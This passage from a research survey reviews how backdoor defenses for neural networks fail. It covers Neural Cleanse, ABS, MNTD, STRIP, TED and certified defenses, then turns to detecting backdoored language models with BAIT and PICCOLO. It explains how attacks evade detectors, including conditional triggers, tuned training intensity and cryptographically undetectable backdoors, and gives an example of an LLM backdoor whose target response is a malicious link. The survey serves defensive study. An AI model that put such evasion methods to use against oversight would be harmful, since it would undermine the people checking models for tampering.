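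Path-Aware Minimization may face the same problem. Min and colleagues tested it only on backdoors planted through the training data, and it relies on triggers reconstructed by BTI-DBF. Unlearning with those triggers left Grond at 99.0%, so the newer repair could start from the wrong trigger and move the model away from a backdoor other than the attacker's.

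## Which defenses fail even when nobody adapts to them?

Grond survived repair because its designers knew how repairs work, but defenses can also fail against attacks designed without that knowledge. A defense that did well in its designers' tests can miss an ordinary backdoor when a user tries it on another dataset, another network or a model from a different training run.

Qiu and colleagues looked for such failures in 2022. They reran the released code of Neural Cleanse, ABS and MNTD against kinds of backdoor those defenses were built to find, varying factors such as the number of classes, the depth of the network and the amount of poisoned data.

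### Models with two classes

The formula for the anomaly index shows why Neural Cleanse can't flag a model that has only two labels. Call the two mask sizes t₁ and t₂, where t₁ is the smaller. The median of two numbers is their midpoint, so both sizes lie (t₂ − t₁) ÷ 2 away from it, and that distance is also the median absolute deviation. The anomaly index is therefore

((t₂ − t₁) ÷ 2) ÷ (1.4826 × (t₂ − t₁) ÷ 2) = 1 ÷ 1.4826 ≈ 0.67

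Neural Cleanse cannot detect a backdoor in a model with only two classes, such as a spam filter or a yes-or-no medical test. It estimates the smallest mask that would push inputs into each class, then computes an anomaly index by dividing each mask size's distance from the median by a scaled median of those distances. With two classes, both sizes are equally far from the median, so masks of 5 and 500 pixels give the same index, 0.67, as masks of 499 and 500. This is below the threshold of 2 that Neural Cleanse uses to flag a backdoor.

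With a third label, Neural Cleanse flags the small mask only if the two clean labels happen to have masks of similar size. With masks of 10, 95 and 105, the median is 95, the median absolute deviation is 10, and the smallest mask has an index of 5.7. If the largest mask is 200 instead of 105, the median absolute deviation rises to 85 and the index is 0.67 again.

A user who runs the code on a two-class model gets a clean verdict, with no warning that the test cannot give any other result. Two-class models were arguably never part of the claim, because Wang and colleagues had assumed that most labels have no backdoor, which is false when one of only two labels has one.

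### Deeper networks and less poison

For their second test of Neural Cleanse, Qiu and colleagues used four large networks with 19 to 152 layers. They trained one clean and one backdoored version of each on CIFAR-10 and on German traffic signs. Every backdoor worked on more than 99% of triggered images, and each backdoored model's accuracy on clean images was within 0.6 percentage points of the clean model's.

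Neural Cleanse succeeded on only one of these eight pairs: VGG19, the shallowest network, on CIFAR-10. In two of the traffic-sign pairs, it flagged the clean model as well as the backdoored one, and in the other five pairs it flagged neither. As the networks got deeper, the anomaly indices of clean and backdoored models moved closer together, and the recovered triggers looked less like the white patch and more like objects of the target class. Qiu and colleagues thought deeper networks extract more abstract features, which may make the search harder, but they didn't test this explanation.

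One pair of models per setting is weak evidence, especially for a method whose result can change from run to run. Wu, Chen and colleagues, in *Supplementary Material of “BackdoorBench”* (2022), repeated their tests with five random seeds and found Neural Cleanse's detection step very unstable. The repair step greatly reduced attack success when the method flagged the model, but the backdoor stayed when it didn't. Some of the seven failures might therefore have come out differently on another run, though that instability is itself a problem for users.

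ABS's success depended on how much of the training data the attacker had poisoned. Qiu and colleagues stamped a patch on 50%, 11% or 1.5% of the training images, and the resulting backdoors worked more than 99% of the time. ABS could detect the backdoor at 50%. At 11% and 1.5%, the triggers it reconstructed worked about as rarely as those from clean models, and their success rates stayed below the 88% needed for an alarm. This may be because heavy poisoning concentrates the backdoor in a few neurons, as ABS requires, while lighter poisoning spreads it out.

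This is a problem for ABS because attackers who poison data usually prefer to poison little of it. It also conflicts with the original paper, which listed poisoning rates of 1%, 9% and 50% but reported only one detection score, close to 100%, so Qiu and colleagues couldn't tell which rate the score belonged to.

In the other ABS test, the attacker starts from a clean model and trains the backdoor into it while keeping every weight within 0.01 of its original value. No neuron can change much, so the backdoor has to use many of them. The backdoor still worked at least 99.7% of the time. Half the training images were poisoned, the rate at which ABS had otherwise succeeded, but on CIFAR-10 with a VGG16 network, ABS's reconstructed triggers worked about as often on the backdoored model (56.0%) as on the clean one (57.7%). Qiu and colleagues count this as an ordinary failure, but it seems closer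 to an adaptive attack, since the attacker must control training and the limit on the weights undermines exactly what ABS assumes.

### What MNTD's score measures

The MNTD paper reports its results as AUC, which doesn't depend on a threshold, but a user needs one to decide whether a model has a backdoor. The released code sets the threshold at the median score of the test models, half of which have backdoors. A user with a single suspect model has no such collection from which to compute a median.

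Qiu and colleagues set MNTD's threshold at the median score of the shadow models, which a user would have. With that threshold, MNTD correctly classified between 49.8% and 52.5% of 512 test models, on handwritten digits and on CIFAR-10. Half of the models were clean, so random guessing would do about as well. The threshold was too low in every case, so MNTD probably flagged almost every model as backdoored.

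MNTD's ranking itself failed when the models were trained for longer. The original test models had been trained for only four passes over their data. When Qiu and colleagues trained the clean ones for eight passes, the AUC on CIFAR-10 fell from 0.96 to about 0.5. They then trained 40 VGG11 models to convergence, as a real supplier would, and the AUC was 0.43. Training the clean models for twice as long as the backdoored ones lowered it to 0.13, which means MNTD usually rated a clean model as more suspicious than a backdoored one. MNTD had apparently learned to give high scores to well-trained models, whether or not they had a backdoor.

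Of the three defenses, Qiu and colleagues considered Neural Cleanse the most robust, even though it is the oldest, because it works in common cases under its threat model. They considered MNTD the least robust.

More recent work has found the same sensitivity in language models and in federated learning, where many clients train one model together. *Rethinking Backdoor Detection Evaluation for Language Models* (2025) tested trigger inversion and meta-classifiers. Both did well on standard benchmarks but much worse when the attacker trained on the poisoned data more or less intensely than the benchmark's default. *On Hyperparameters and Backdoor-Resistance in Horizontal Federated Learning* (2025) reports that the honest clients' training settings affect how often a backdoor works. It recommends testing new attacks against well-chosen honest settings, and testing defenses against attackers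 who tune their own settings in response.

### Nine attacks on the same defenses

Veldanda and Garg made the first side-by-side comparison in 2020. They criticized defense papers for trying too few of the attacker's possible training settings, making narrow assumptions about triggers and targets, and not checking whether an attacker could break those assumptions. They then built nine backdoored models and ran the defenses on all of them. The table gives attack success for every defense except STRIP, for which it gives the share of triggered images that it accepted while rejecting 3% of clean ones. An asterisk means Veldanda and Garg had to give Neural Cleanse the target label.

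| Trigger and task | No defense | Fine-pruning | Neural Cleanse | Accepted by STRIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All-to-all pattern, digits | 95.9% | 57.4% | failed | 99.2% |
| Clean-label noise, digits | 100% | 14.7% | 4.8%* | 43.5% |
| Triangle and square together, CIFAR-10 | 99.9% | 99.6% | 99.8%* | 22.2% |
| Post-it, traffic signs | 99.8% | 99.7% | 12.4% | 100% |
| Photo filter, traffic signs | 90.1% | 45.5% | 29.0% | 99.95% |
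| Sunglasses, faces | 99.98% | 96.0% | 38.1%* | 10.3% |
| Lipstick, faces | 91.5% | 90.5% | 28.4%* | 18.4% |
| Three triggers, one label, faces | 92–100% | 45–95% | 0–9%* | 6–64% |
| Three triggers, three labels, faces | 91–100% | 0–82% | 0–96%* | 16–54% |

Veldanda and Garg counted a defense as successful if it brought attack success below 20%, a threshold they called generous. Fine-pruning succeeded against one attack and Neural Cleanse against three, though Neural Cleanse had help with two of them. By their count, STRIP succeeded only on the sunglasses and lipstick models. ABS ran on only one of the nine models. A fifth defense, which reconstructs a distribution of triggers, succeeded on two models, again with help. It also cut accuracy on the sunglasses model from 97.9% to 77.6%.

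Some of these attacks fall outside what the designers claimed to stop. Fine-pruning's failure against the sunglasses backdoor is harder to excuse, because Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg had used it to stop a sunglasses backdoor completely in 2018. Veldanda and Garg kept the trigger and changed training settings such as the learning rate, the batch size and the initial weights. Clean faces then activated the backdoor neurons too, so the defense missed them because it prunes neurons that stay quiet on clean inputs. But Veldanda and Garg had searched for settings that would have this effect, so their result shows that such settings exist, not how common they are.

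Fine-pruning's results against BadNets, the simplest known attack, vary widely between studies. *TrojanZoo*, an open-source platform that runs many attacks and defenses with the same code, reported in 2020 that fine-pruning cut the attack's success rate from 93.3% to 10.4%. The rate after fine-pruning was 71.7% in the Grond study and 96.0% for the sunglasses model.

STRIP also failed within its scope on the Post-it, a patch that works on any sign and always produces the same label. Gao and colleagues had reported no errors on traffic signs with a patch. In *TrojanZoo*, STRIP caught only 7% of images with a BadNets trigger at a 5% false alarm rate, barely better than random flagging. Yet it caught 99% of images from IMC, a stronger attack that optimizes the trigger and the model together. STRIP blends images and looks for a trigger that still dominates, as IMC's does, while a weaker trigger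 may fade in the blend.

DeepInspect, which generates possible triggers with a second network, and NeuronInspect, which compares explanation heatmaps, did worse still in *TrojanZoo*. Neither scanner gave the target label an average anomaly index above 2 for any of the eight attacks, while Neural Cleanse did so for six. ABS gave the clearest signal overall, in contrast to Qiu and colleagues' results. *TrojanZoo* used its own training recipes, so the difference could again come from how each backdoor was planted.

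Repairs can also leave a model worse off. After *TrojanZoo* applied unlearning to a backdoored model with ten labels, Neural Cleanse did not flag it. But ABS then found a patch for each of the ten labels, with a mask size of about 16, that worked roughly 94% of the time. Before the repair, only the real target label had such a patch. The result was the same when the repair used the attacker's actual trigger, so poor reconstruction of the trigger was not the cause. ABS also found similar patches for all ten labels in a model whose attacker had adapted it to evade STRIP, so a defender who ran both STRIP and ABS would have caught that attack.

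*BackdoorBench* (2024) is the largest of these comparisons, with 20 attacks, 32 defenses and 11,492 combinations of attack, defense and setting. In the 2022 supplement, Wu and colleagues reported that attack success after a defense usually rose with the amount of poisoned data, but sometimes rose and then collapsed, perhaps because heavy poisoning is easier to detect. When attention distillation was used against BadNets, attack success kept rising on one network but rose and then fell on two others. They also reported that adversarial neuron pruning was unsuitable for networks without batch normalization, a common layer that rescales activations.

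### Sunglasses, smiles and rain

Most of these tests add the trigger to an image digitally. For *Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Learning Systems in the Physical World*, Wenger, Passanati and colleagues (2020) took 3,205 photographs of ten volunteers, with and without seven ordinary objects on or near their faces. The attacker relabeled photographs that showed one object, such as a bandana or a piece of white tape, but did not control training. On the VGG16 face-recognition model, six of the seven objects triggered the target label at least 98% of the time. Earrings triggered it much less often, because features off the face had little effect on the model's output.

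An attacker may not need to photograph people wearing the trigger. Wenger and colleagues also pasted pictures of sunglasses and bandanas onto clean training images, and people could then activate the backdoor by wearing real ones.

All four defenses tested against physical triggers did badly. Neural Cleanse flagged six of the ten models that had stickers as the trigger, but none that had a bandana or a temporary tattoo. STRIP caught between 11% and 41% of triggered photographs, depending on the object. Spectral signatures found a little over 40% of the poisoned photographs, and retraining on the filtered data lowered attack success by less than two percentage points. Activation clustering missed 35% to 76% of the poisoned photographs and wrongly flagged 58% to 74% of the clean ones.

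Wenger and colleagues explain the filters' failure by the nature of the trigger. A network that recognizes faces already has features for things people wear, so photographs with and without the object activate many of the same neurons. Another possible explanation is the amount of poisoned data. A quarter of the training set was poisoned and given the target label. With equal numbers of clean photographs for each of the ten people, about 77% of the examples with that label would have been poisoned. The guarantee for spectral signatures doesn't cover a proportion that high, and the size test in activation clustering would flag the clean cluster instead of the poisoned one. The results for these two filters are therefore weaker evidence against them than they appear. STRIP doesn't use the training data, so its failure can't have this cause.

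A backdoor can also depend on something in the scene besides the trigger. Ma, Qiu and colleagues (2023), in *Watch Out! Simple Horizontal Class Backdoor Can Trivially Evade Defense*, describe a face-recognition model that mistakes anyone who both wears sunglasses and smiles for the administrator. They call this a horizontal class backdoor. Unlike a source-specific backdoor, it works on some images in every class, because the extra condition, such as a smile or rain around a road sign, can occur in any class.

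An attacker can plant a backdoor that requires both a trigger and a second condition, such as a smile. The attacker adds the trigger to smiling faces and labels them as the target, then adds the same trigger to faces without a smile and keeps their correct labels. Ma and colleagues used a plain white square as the trigger, with rain, smiles, open mouths, eyeglasses or black paper as the second condition. When the attacker controlled only the data, the attack succeeded between 92.6% and 99.2% of the time with both present. The square alone worked at most 9.6% of the time, and the second condition alone at most 7.5%.

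They tested eleven defenses and reported that none was robust:

- Neural Cleanse flagged none of the models, and average anomaly indices were between 1.55 and 1.72.
- STRIP accepted every triggered traffic sign at a 1% false alarm rate, and 79.3% of triggered faces with a data-only attacker.
- SCAn missed between 62% and 90% of the poisoned datasets.
- Attention distillation left attack success above 91% on traffic signs, even with all the clean training data.

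Neural Cleanse and STRIP assume a trigger that works on nearly any image, so this attack is outside their scope, although the attacker doesn't have to know that either defense exists. ABS and MNTD also failed, but it is unclear how much the new kind of backdoor mattered. Ma and colleagues poisoned 12% to 15% of the data, and ABS had already missed ordinary backdoors when 11% was poisoned. MNTD had already failed on fully trained models. MM-BD, a newer scanner, at first detected seven of ten models. It detected none of the ten that Ma and colleagues then trained with attack success held to about 90%, so that result is partly adaptive.

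### What defense papers test

In a November 2025 review of 183 defense papers, Abad and colleagues examined how common such gaps are. They write in their introduction that more than 73% of the defenses were tested on MNIST, the standard set of handwritten digits, or on CIFAR-10. In their conclusion, they make the stronger claim that 73% were tested *only* on these two small datasets. About 20% of the papers used ImageNet-1K, which has over a million photographs. Most papers tried between one and five attacks, and about 5% reported running time.

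The review also reran 15 defenses against five existing attacks on MNIST, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet-1K, in more than 3,000 experiments with four networks. On MNIST, attention distillation and a newer method, PDB, typically cut attack success to between 10% and 18% and kept clean accuracy above 90%. On ImageNet-1K, attention distillation badly damaged the model and PDB didn't finish within the time limit. Only Meta-Sift worked on that dataset, with attack success at or below 1% and clean accuracy between 66% and 80%.

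On CIFAR-100, applying Meta-Sift or AIBD as a precaution would also have ruined a model that nobody had attacked. Without an attack, average clean accuracy was 12.6% with Meta-Sift and 3.6% with AIBD.

Spectral signatures usually kept accuracy high on CIFAR-100 but did little against the backdoor. Average attack success after filtering was 41.4% when 0.5% of the data was poisoned and 95.3% when 20% was. This test is harder than the poisoning rates suggest, because each class in CIFAR-100 makes up only 1% of the data. An attacker who relabels 1% of the images therefore fills half of the target class with poison, compared with about a tenth on CIFAR-10. So for attacks that change labels, the filter's guarantee did not apply at poisoning rates of 1% and above.

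Abad and colleagues used each defense's default settings and admit that this probably made several defenses look worse than they are, but they consider it the only fair and realistic choice. Wu and colleagues had similarly argued for *BackdoorBench* that searching for the best settings would be of little use to someone who has no rule for choosing them in practice. A defender who doesn't know the attack can't tune against it, though they could at least check that the defense doesn't damage a clean model.

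About 58% of the defense papers reviewed by Abad and colleagues consider an adaptive attacker, with roughly 55% at AI conferences and 67% at security conferences. But they write in their introduction that researchers "almost never" test defenses against attackers who know the mechanism, which contradicts that figure, and they don't reconcile the two. The 58% is more reliable because it comes from reading the papers one by one, but it counts any paper that considers such an attacker, however mild the test. The designers of attention distillation, for instance, only moved a patch and changed its brightness. The review's own reruns can't show how well the defenses resist adaptation, because all five attacks already existed and none was tailored to the defense it faced.

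## Do defenses designed for adaptive attackers hold up better?

About 58% of defense papers consider an adaptive attacker, but many do so only after the defense is finished. A few defenses began as responses to specific attacks, such as fine-pruning for pruning-aware backdoors and SCAn for source-specific ones. TED (topological evolution dynamics) has gone through more rounds of attack and revision than most defenses. It came out in 2024, adaptive attacks weakened it, and two revisions followed in 2025.

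### How TED follows an image through the network

TED screens incoming images, as STRIP does, but it leaves the image unchanged and examines every layer of the network. A backdoored network gives a stop sign with a white square the same label as a real 80 km/h sign. In the early layers, though, the altered stop sign's activations resemble those of other stop signs, and they come to resemble those of 80 km/h signs only in later layers.

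To detect this move, the defender keeps a set of clean, correctly labeled images. Suppose the network labels an incoming image x as "80". At each layer l, TED sorts the clean images by how close their activations are to those of x, and K_l(x) is the position of the first 80 sign in that list. The result is one number per layer:

TED(x) = [K₁(x), K₂(x), …, K_N(x)]

In a hypothetical four-layer network, a real 80 sign might give [3, 2, 1, 1] and the altered stop sign [40, 35, 12, 1]. Both lists end in 1, so the final layer alone would not separate them. TED learns from clean images which lists are normal and flags images whose lists don't fit.

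### What the revision changed

Qi and colleagues' Adaptive-Blend and Adaptive-Patch weaken this signal by leaving triggered images closer to clean ones in many layers. *TED-LaST* (2025), by some of the same researchers as TED, attributes TED's vulnerability to two features of its design. TED learns one standard of normality from all classes together, so a triggered image passes if its list would be normal for any class. TED also gives every layer equal weight, so small differences in a few informative layers can be obscured by ordinary variation in the others.

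The designers then added up how far each image moves between layers:

distance = |K₂ − K₁| + |K₃ − K₂| + … + |K_N − K_(N−1)|

In the invented example, the real 80 sign has a distance of 2 and the altered stop sign 39. Under the adaptive attacks, triggered images still tended to have larger distances than clean images of the target class. TED-LaST therefore trains a separate detector for each class and compares an image labeled "80" only with clean images that got the same label.

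It also multiplies each K_l by a weight between 0 and 1. The weight is high if clean images of the class form a distinct group in that layer and low if they mix with other classes. With weights of 0, 0.2, 0.9 and 1, the two lists become [0, 0.4, 0.9, 1] and [0, 7, 10.8, 1].

### TED-LaST with and without adaptation

The TED-LaST paper tests its defense with 200 clean images per class and a threshold set to flag 5% of clean inputs. It reports precision (the share of flagged images that had a trigger) and the F1 score, which combines precision with recall (the share of triggered images caught). The table shows recall, calculated from precision and F1.

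| Attack | TED, CIFAR-10 | TED-LaST, CIFAR-10 | TED, traffic signs | TED-LaST, traffic signs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary square | 91% | 99% | 99% | 99% |
| Adaptive-Blend | 57% | 93% | 96% | 97% |
| Adaptive-Patch | 70% | 91% | 45% | almost 100% |
| Changing target, partial triggers | 44% | 80% | almost 100% | almost 100% |
| Changing target, partial triggers, some correct labels | 67% | 85% | 96% | almost 100% |

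TED detected the ordinary square trigger on both datasets, so its failures elsewhere aren't due to a broken implementation. TED-LaST, the revised version, clearly did better where TED had been weak, but it still missed a fifth of the triggered images in its worst CIFAR-10 test.

The designers built the attacks in the last two rows themselves. In both, the target label depends on the class of the original image and the strength of the trigger. Adding correctly labeled images to this attack made it easier to detect, so combining more evasion methods doesn't always make an attack stronger. The last attack also reduced clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 78.8%, compared with 86.4% for the ordinary square.

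None of these attacks targets TED-LaST. Qi and colleagues published their attacks before TED existed, and the versions by TED-LaST's designers don't use its class detectors or layer weights. By the standard in *Obfuscated Gradients*, these are adaptive attacks on older defenses. An attacker who knew TED-LaST could train a practice model, compute the weighted lists for different triggers, and choose the trigger whose lists were closest to those of the target class. An attacker who controlled training could add the lists to the loss.

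A second revision, *TED++* (Le, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), came from a team that shares two members with the first. It points out that ranks ignore absolute distance, so an image can lie far from every clean image and still have an 80 sign as its nearest neighbor. TED++ estimates how far the clean images of a class spread in each layer, and gives the worst possible rank to any image outside that range.

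With only five clean images per class on CIFAR-10, TED had an AUC of 0.62 against Adaptive-Blend, and TED++ had 0.93. Across nine attacks, TED averaged 0.83 and TED++ averaged 0.97. TED++ did worse than TED on two older attacks, the static blended trigger (0.92 against 0.99) and the warped images of WaNet (0.92 against 0.97). Le and colleagues argue that a poisoned input's path through the network inherently differs from a clean one's. Their results can't establish this, because none of the nine attacks was designed to evade TED++. The comparison also leaves out TED-LaST.

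### Guarantees against a limited number of poisoned images

A certified defense avoids this cycle with a proof that covers every attack up to a stated size. One simple way to get such a proof is to split the training set into k equal groups, train a separate network on each, and combine their predictions by vote.

Suppose an attacker alters p training images without moving any image to another group. At most p networks can change. Each of them can take one vote from the winning label and give it to the runner-up, which narrows the gap by two. If the winner has n₁ votes and the runner-up n₂, the attacker can't have changed the result as long as

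n₁ − n₂ > 2p

The guarantee holds for any trigger, any false labels and any knowledge the attacker has of the defense. For an image that carries the trigger, it means the networks would have given the same label without the poisoning, though that label may still be wrong.

The guarantee covers only small attacks. With 50 networks on CIFAR-10, each trains on 1,000 of the 50,000 images. If 35 vote "cat" and ten vote "dog", the gap is 25 and the guarantee covers 12 altered images, or 0.024% of the data. The gap can never exceed the number of networks, so covering the 300 images that Adaptive-Blend altered would take more than 600 networks, even if they all agreed. Each would train on about 83 images, or about eight per class. Covering a BadNets attack on 5% of the data would take more than 5,000 networks, each trained on fewer than ten images. Networks trained on so little data would be far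 less accurate than one trained on the whole set.

Other methods try to avoid splitting the data. *Abstract Gradient Training* (2025) calculates a limit on how much a small number of poisoned examples can affect training, however drastically the attacker changes them. It never certifies a vulnerable model as safe, but it may fail to certify a safe one. *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* (2026) removes the second error and applies to standard training.

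Detection can also be certified. Lin and colleagues describe RPP, the filter that measures how stable predictions are under noise, as the first certified method for finding poisoned training examples. The certificate evidently doesn't cover every attack, since RPP missed many of the poisoned examples in the hardest of its designers' own adaptive tests.

### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

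Some proven results also favor the attacker, including two in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) about an attacker who trains a model for someone else.

The first applies to any model but assumes the defender can only submit inputs and see outputs. It uses a digital signature, a string that only the holder of a secret key can produce but that anyone can check with a public key. The attacker adds a signature check to the model and hides a valid signature in small changes to an input, such as the last digits of a requested loan amount. If the signature scheme is secure, no efficient algorithm without the secret key can find even one input on which the backdoored model differs from the original. A defender who can read the model's code might still notice the check.

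The second result holds even if the defender sees all the weights and the training data. The attacker runs the agreed training method on the agreed data and tampers only with the random numbers the method uses. The proof covers two kinds of simple network that rely on random features, and for each it assumes that no efficient algorithm solves a particular mathematical problem. For one kind, the problem is Continuous Learning With Errors, which is related to the problems behind some modern encryption. For the other, it is sparse PCA, which involves finding a faint signal hidden along a few unknown coordinates of random data.

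No filter or scanner discussed in this report could reliably catch such a backdoor without solving one of these problems. But neither kind of network resembles the deep networks in the experiments above. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) also points out that the construction based on Continuous Learning With Errors gives the attacker no real advantage, because anyone without the key can efficiently find alterations that fool the model at least as well.

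Their construction works in deep networks and gives the attacker a provable advantage. It requires a fixed random first layer that compresses the input into fewer values, later layers that neither exaggerate nor erase differences too much, and inputs made of whole numbers. The backdoor is a secret vector that can be added to any input to get a different input with almost the same output. This could make a recognition system confuse two different images, but it gives the attacker less power than choosing a target label would.

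The statistical distance between the honest and backdoored models is about √(m/n), so no test can tell them apart with a greater advantage than that, however much computing power it has. If the first layer compresses n = 10,000 values to m = 100, the limit is about 0.1, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors.

*Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*, described earlier, hides a backdoor with a target label in pretrained image classifiers, including vision transformers, which are closer to the models people use. Its proof also relies on the hardness of sparse PCA. The trigger worked at least 93.5% of the time on CIFAR-10, and clean accuracy fell by 1.5 to 8.5 percentage points across all settings.

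The proof compares the backdoored model with a clean model whose weights have random noise added, not with the original. A platform could therefore reject every model with such noise without contradicting the theorem, though it would also reject harmless models. Buyers who know what accuracy to expect might also notice the larger accuracy losses.

An attacker who can only supply mislabeled data is less able to hide a backdoor. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, proves that if poisoned labels can teach a model to recognize a trigger, a defender can learn to recognize it too. The defender runs the attacker's training procedure on their own labeled examples and records which inputs activate the backdoor. This requires as many examples as the attacker used, drawn from the same distribution and correctly marked as triggered or not. The theorem rules out a cryptographic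 barrier to detection, but defenders seldom have such examples, so it doesn't provide a practical detector. It also doesn't cover an attacker who optimizes the poisoned inputs or sets the model's weights directly.

### Removing a backdoor without finding it

A defender may be able to remove a backdoor that they can't detect. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) does this by never relying on the model's answer to the input in question.

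In a simplified case, inputs and outputs are whole numbers from 0 to 100 that wrap around, so 0 follows 100, and the correct answer is always 3x. The attacker's model is wrong on at most 15% of inputs, including x = 10. The defender picks a random number r, runs the model on x + r and on r, and subtracts the second answer from the first. If r is 57, the correct answers for 67 and 57 are 100 and 70, and their difference is 30, the correct answer for 10.

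Each question on its own is about a completely random number, so each answer is wrong at most 15% of the time. Both answers are therefore correct at least 70% of the time, whichever inputs the attacker corrupted. Repeating this with new random numbers and taking the most common result makes an error very unlikely.

The method works because the true labels follow a known kind of rule. The proofs cover labels that are close to a linear function, a polynomial, or a class of functions that includes small decision trees. They hold however the attacker built the model. But nobody knows a comparable rule that connects a photograph of a stop sign to random photographs, so the method doesn't yet protect image classifiers.

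Adding random noise to an image and averaging the predictions is more practical but gives weaker protection. All the noisy copies lie near the original image, and an attacker who trained the model can corrupt its predictions throughout that region. The 2022 paper similarly concludes that noise can neutralize a backdoor only if the defender knows how large a change the trigger makes, and that an attacker who knows the noise level can choose a larger change. The paper also proves that signature-based backdoors can survive further training by gradient descent.

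### Defenses that outsiders attacked

In the study that introduced Grond, Xu, Liu and colleagues tested 17 defenses, including the nine repairs mentioned earlier. One of those repairs, FT-SAM, adjusts unusually large weights. On CIFAR-10, it cut the success rate of each of the 12 existing attacks to 24% or less. On a 200-class subset of ImageNet, however, two of those attacks still succeeded 98.9% and 83.4% of the time after the repair, and Grond succeeded 95% of the time.

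CT, which looks for poisoned training images, is the best example of a defense that held up. It trains a network on the suspect data and clean images with random labels. The random labels destroy the network's ability to recognize ordinary objects, such as cats and trucks, but don't affect the link between a trigger and its target label. CT then flags the images whose labels the network still predicts correctly.

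CT detected every BadNets image at all five poisoning rates. It also detected 494 of 500 Adaptive-Patch images and wrongly flagged 570 of 49,500 clean ones. When the attacker poisoned only 150 images, CT detected 86. SPECTRE had detected none in Qi and colleagues' main test, which used about as many poisoned images. However, Adaptive-Patch predates CT and doesn't target it.

CT's result against Grond, an outside attack, depended on how many training images were altered. With 2,500 altered, CT found 2,499 and wrongly flagged 671 clean images. Grond alters only images of the target class, so the attacker had changed half of that class. With 500 altered, the attack was almost as effective, still working 92.5% of the time, but CT found only 208 of the altered images and wrongly flagged 6,690 clean ones. Grond's trigger resembles ordinary features of the target class, so CT's random labels disrupt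 it too.

The same study provides a direct check on FeatureRE, whose designers had argued that evasion would cost the attacker accuracy. FeatureRE detected none of 60 Grond models, and Grond's clean accuracy was between 93.4% and 94.4%, compared with 87.4% for the attack that FeatureRE's designers had built. Other defenses allow a similar comparison:

| Defense | The designers' own adaptive test | A later outside attack |
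|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse | Failed when many labels had backdoors | Planting one for every label evaded it |
| SentiNet | At best about 10% of attempts evaded it | A retrained model moved the heatmap off the trigger |
| SCAn | 10,000 rounds of adjusting the trigger barely lowered its score | Correct labels and partial triggers evaded it |
| ABS | Caught all three attacks after a wider search | An attack on its search objective evaded it |
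| FeatureRE | Evasion was partial and cost accuracy | Grond evaded it at little cost |

The designers' own tests were a good predictor of what outsiders would find only when the defense failed them. The comparison may be somewhat unfair to defenses, since researchers have less reason to publish failed attacks. Still, the outside attackers often succeeded by changing something the designers had kept fixed. SentiNet's designers varied the patch but not the model, and SCAn's varied the trigger but not the way they labeled images. TED-LaST was tested against changes to the trigger, the labels and the target, but not against attacks aimed at the detector's own score, so its results are little evidence of how it would fare against them.

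## Does the same pattern appear in language models?

The same pattern has appeared in language models so far, although detectors for these models are newer and outsiders have attacked fewer of them. Most of the defenses above are for image classifiers, which choose one label from a fixed list. A language model generates free text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, choosing each from a vocabulary of tens or hundreds of thousands.

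Triggers also vary more. *Lethe* (2025) lists attacks that use one fixed phrase, attacks that need several phrases together, and attacks triggered by a topic, a grammatical structure or a writing style, with no fixed wording.

### Why a scan over every label doesn't carry over

Neural Cleanse searches for a trigger once per label. An equivalent method for free text would need one search for every response the attacker might want. *BAIT* (Shen, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) points out that Llama 2's vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows 32,000⁷, or about 3 × 10³¹, seven-token sequences.

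Even a defender who knew the target text would have to find the trigger. Gradient descent can adjust a pixel in small steps, but words are discrete. Shen and colleagues tried to find the trigger and target together in a Llama 2 model they had backdoored. Four existing search methods all ended with a loss of about 4.5, compared with 0.1 for the real trigger and target.

Some words steer even a model that has no backdoor. *Inverting Trojans in LLMs* (2025) gives the example of "magnificent", which pushes a model toward a "positive" answer, and recommends excluding such words from the search for triggers.

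### Text classifiers and training intensity

Language models that only sort text into a few labels are an easier case, because the defender can try each label. Two detectors, PICCOLO and DBS, use gradient descent to adjust a weighted mixture of words and then look for real words in the result.

Yan, Mo and colleagues tested PICCOLO and DBS in *Rethinking Backdoor Detection Evaluation for Language Models*, along with a meta-classifier that uses statistics of a model's weights. They first ran the detectors on 140 sentiment classifiers from TrojAI, the US program described earlier. PICCOLO caught 81% of the backdoored models, and the other two caught 69% each. False positive rates were 4% for PICCOLO, 17% for DBS and zero for the meta-classifier.

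They then planted their own backdoors in a small language model, RoBERTa-base, and varied only how intensely it trained on the poisoned data. Conservative training used less poison and smaller updates than usual, and stopped as soon as the trigger worked 70% of the time. Aggressive training used larger updates and continued long after the model had learned the backdoor.

Each of these made backdoors harder to detect than default training did in 12 of 18 combinations of dataset, trigger and detector. In the most extreme case, the meta-classifier's detection rate on hate-speech models fell from 100% to 0%. Accuracy on clean inputs stayed within two percentage points of the default models', and the triggers still worked at least 74% of the time.

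Conservative and aggressive training hinder a trigger search in different ways. In one conservatively trained model, the loss at the real trigger was about 5.0, compared with 0.6 after default training, so a search that reached the trigger probably wouldn't have flagged it. Aggressive training removed the slopes that guide gradient descent toward the trigger, much as *Gradient Shaping* did for images. It also changed the weights so much that the model no longer resembled the examples the meta-classifier was trained on.

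These tests covered one small model and two datasets, and they measured detection only on backdoored models. PICCOLO also caught almost none of the new sentiment models after default training, so its failures on that dataset are weak evidence about the effect of training intensity. Yan and colleagues suggest training meta-classifiers on models trained at varied intensities, but didn't test this.

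### BAIT looks for the attacker's text

BAIT, Shen and colleagues' detector for models that write free text, searches for the attacker's target response instead of the trigger. It assumes the attacker wants the same response to every prompt that contains the trigger.

Suppose 100 of 10,000 training answers are the attacker's "Click [malicious link] for more information", and only two ordinary answers begin with "Click". Then 100 of the 102 answers that begin with "Click" continue with the link, so the model tends to write the link after "Click" even when the prompt has no trigger. Under simplifying assumptions, Shen and colleagues proved a lower bound on the probability of each next token in the attacker's target answer. With values from a real attack on Llama 3, that bound was 0.78.

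The defender therefore only has to guess the first token. BAIT appends each token in the vocabulary to 20 ordinary prompts and examines how the model continues. After most tokens, the continuations differ from prompt to prompt. After the first token of the target, they should agree. BAIT scores each sequence as follows:

Q-score = average, over the tokens after the first, of the token's mean probability across the prompts

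It flags the model if the best sequence scores above 0.9.

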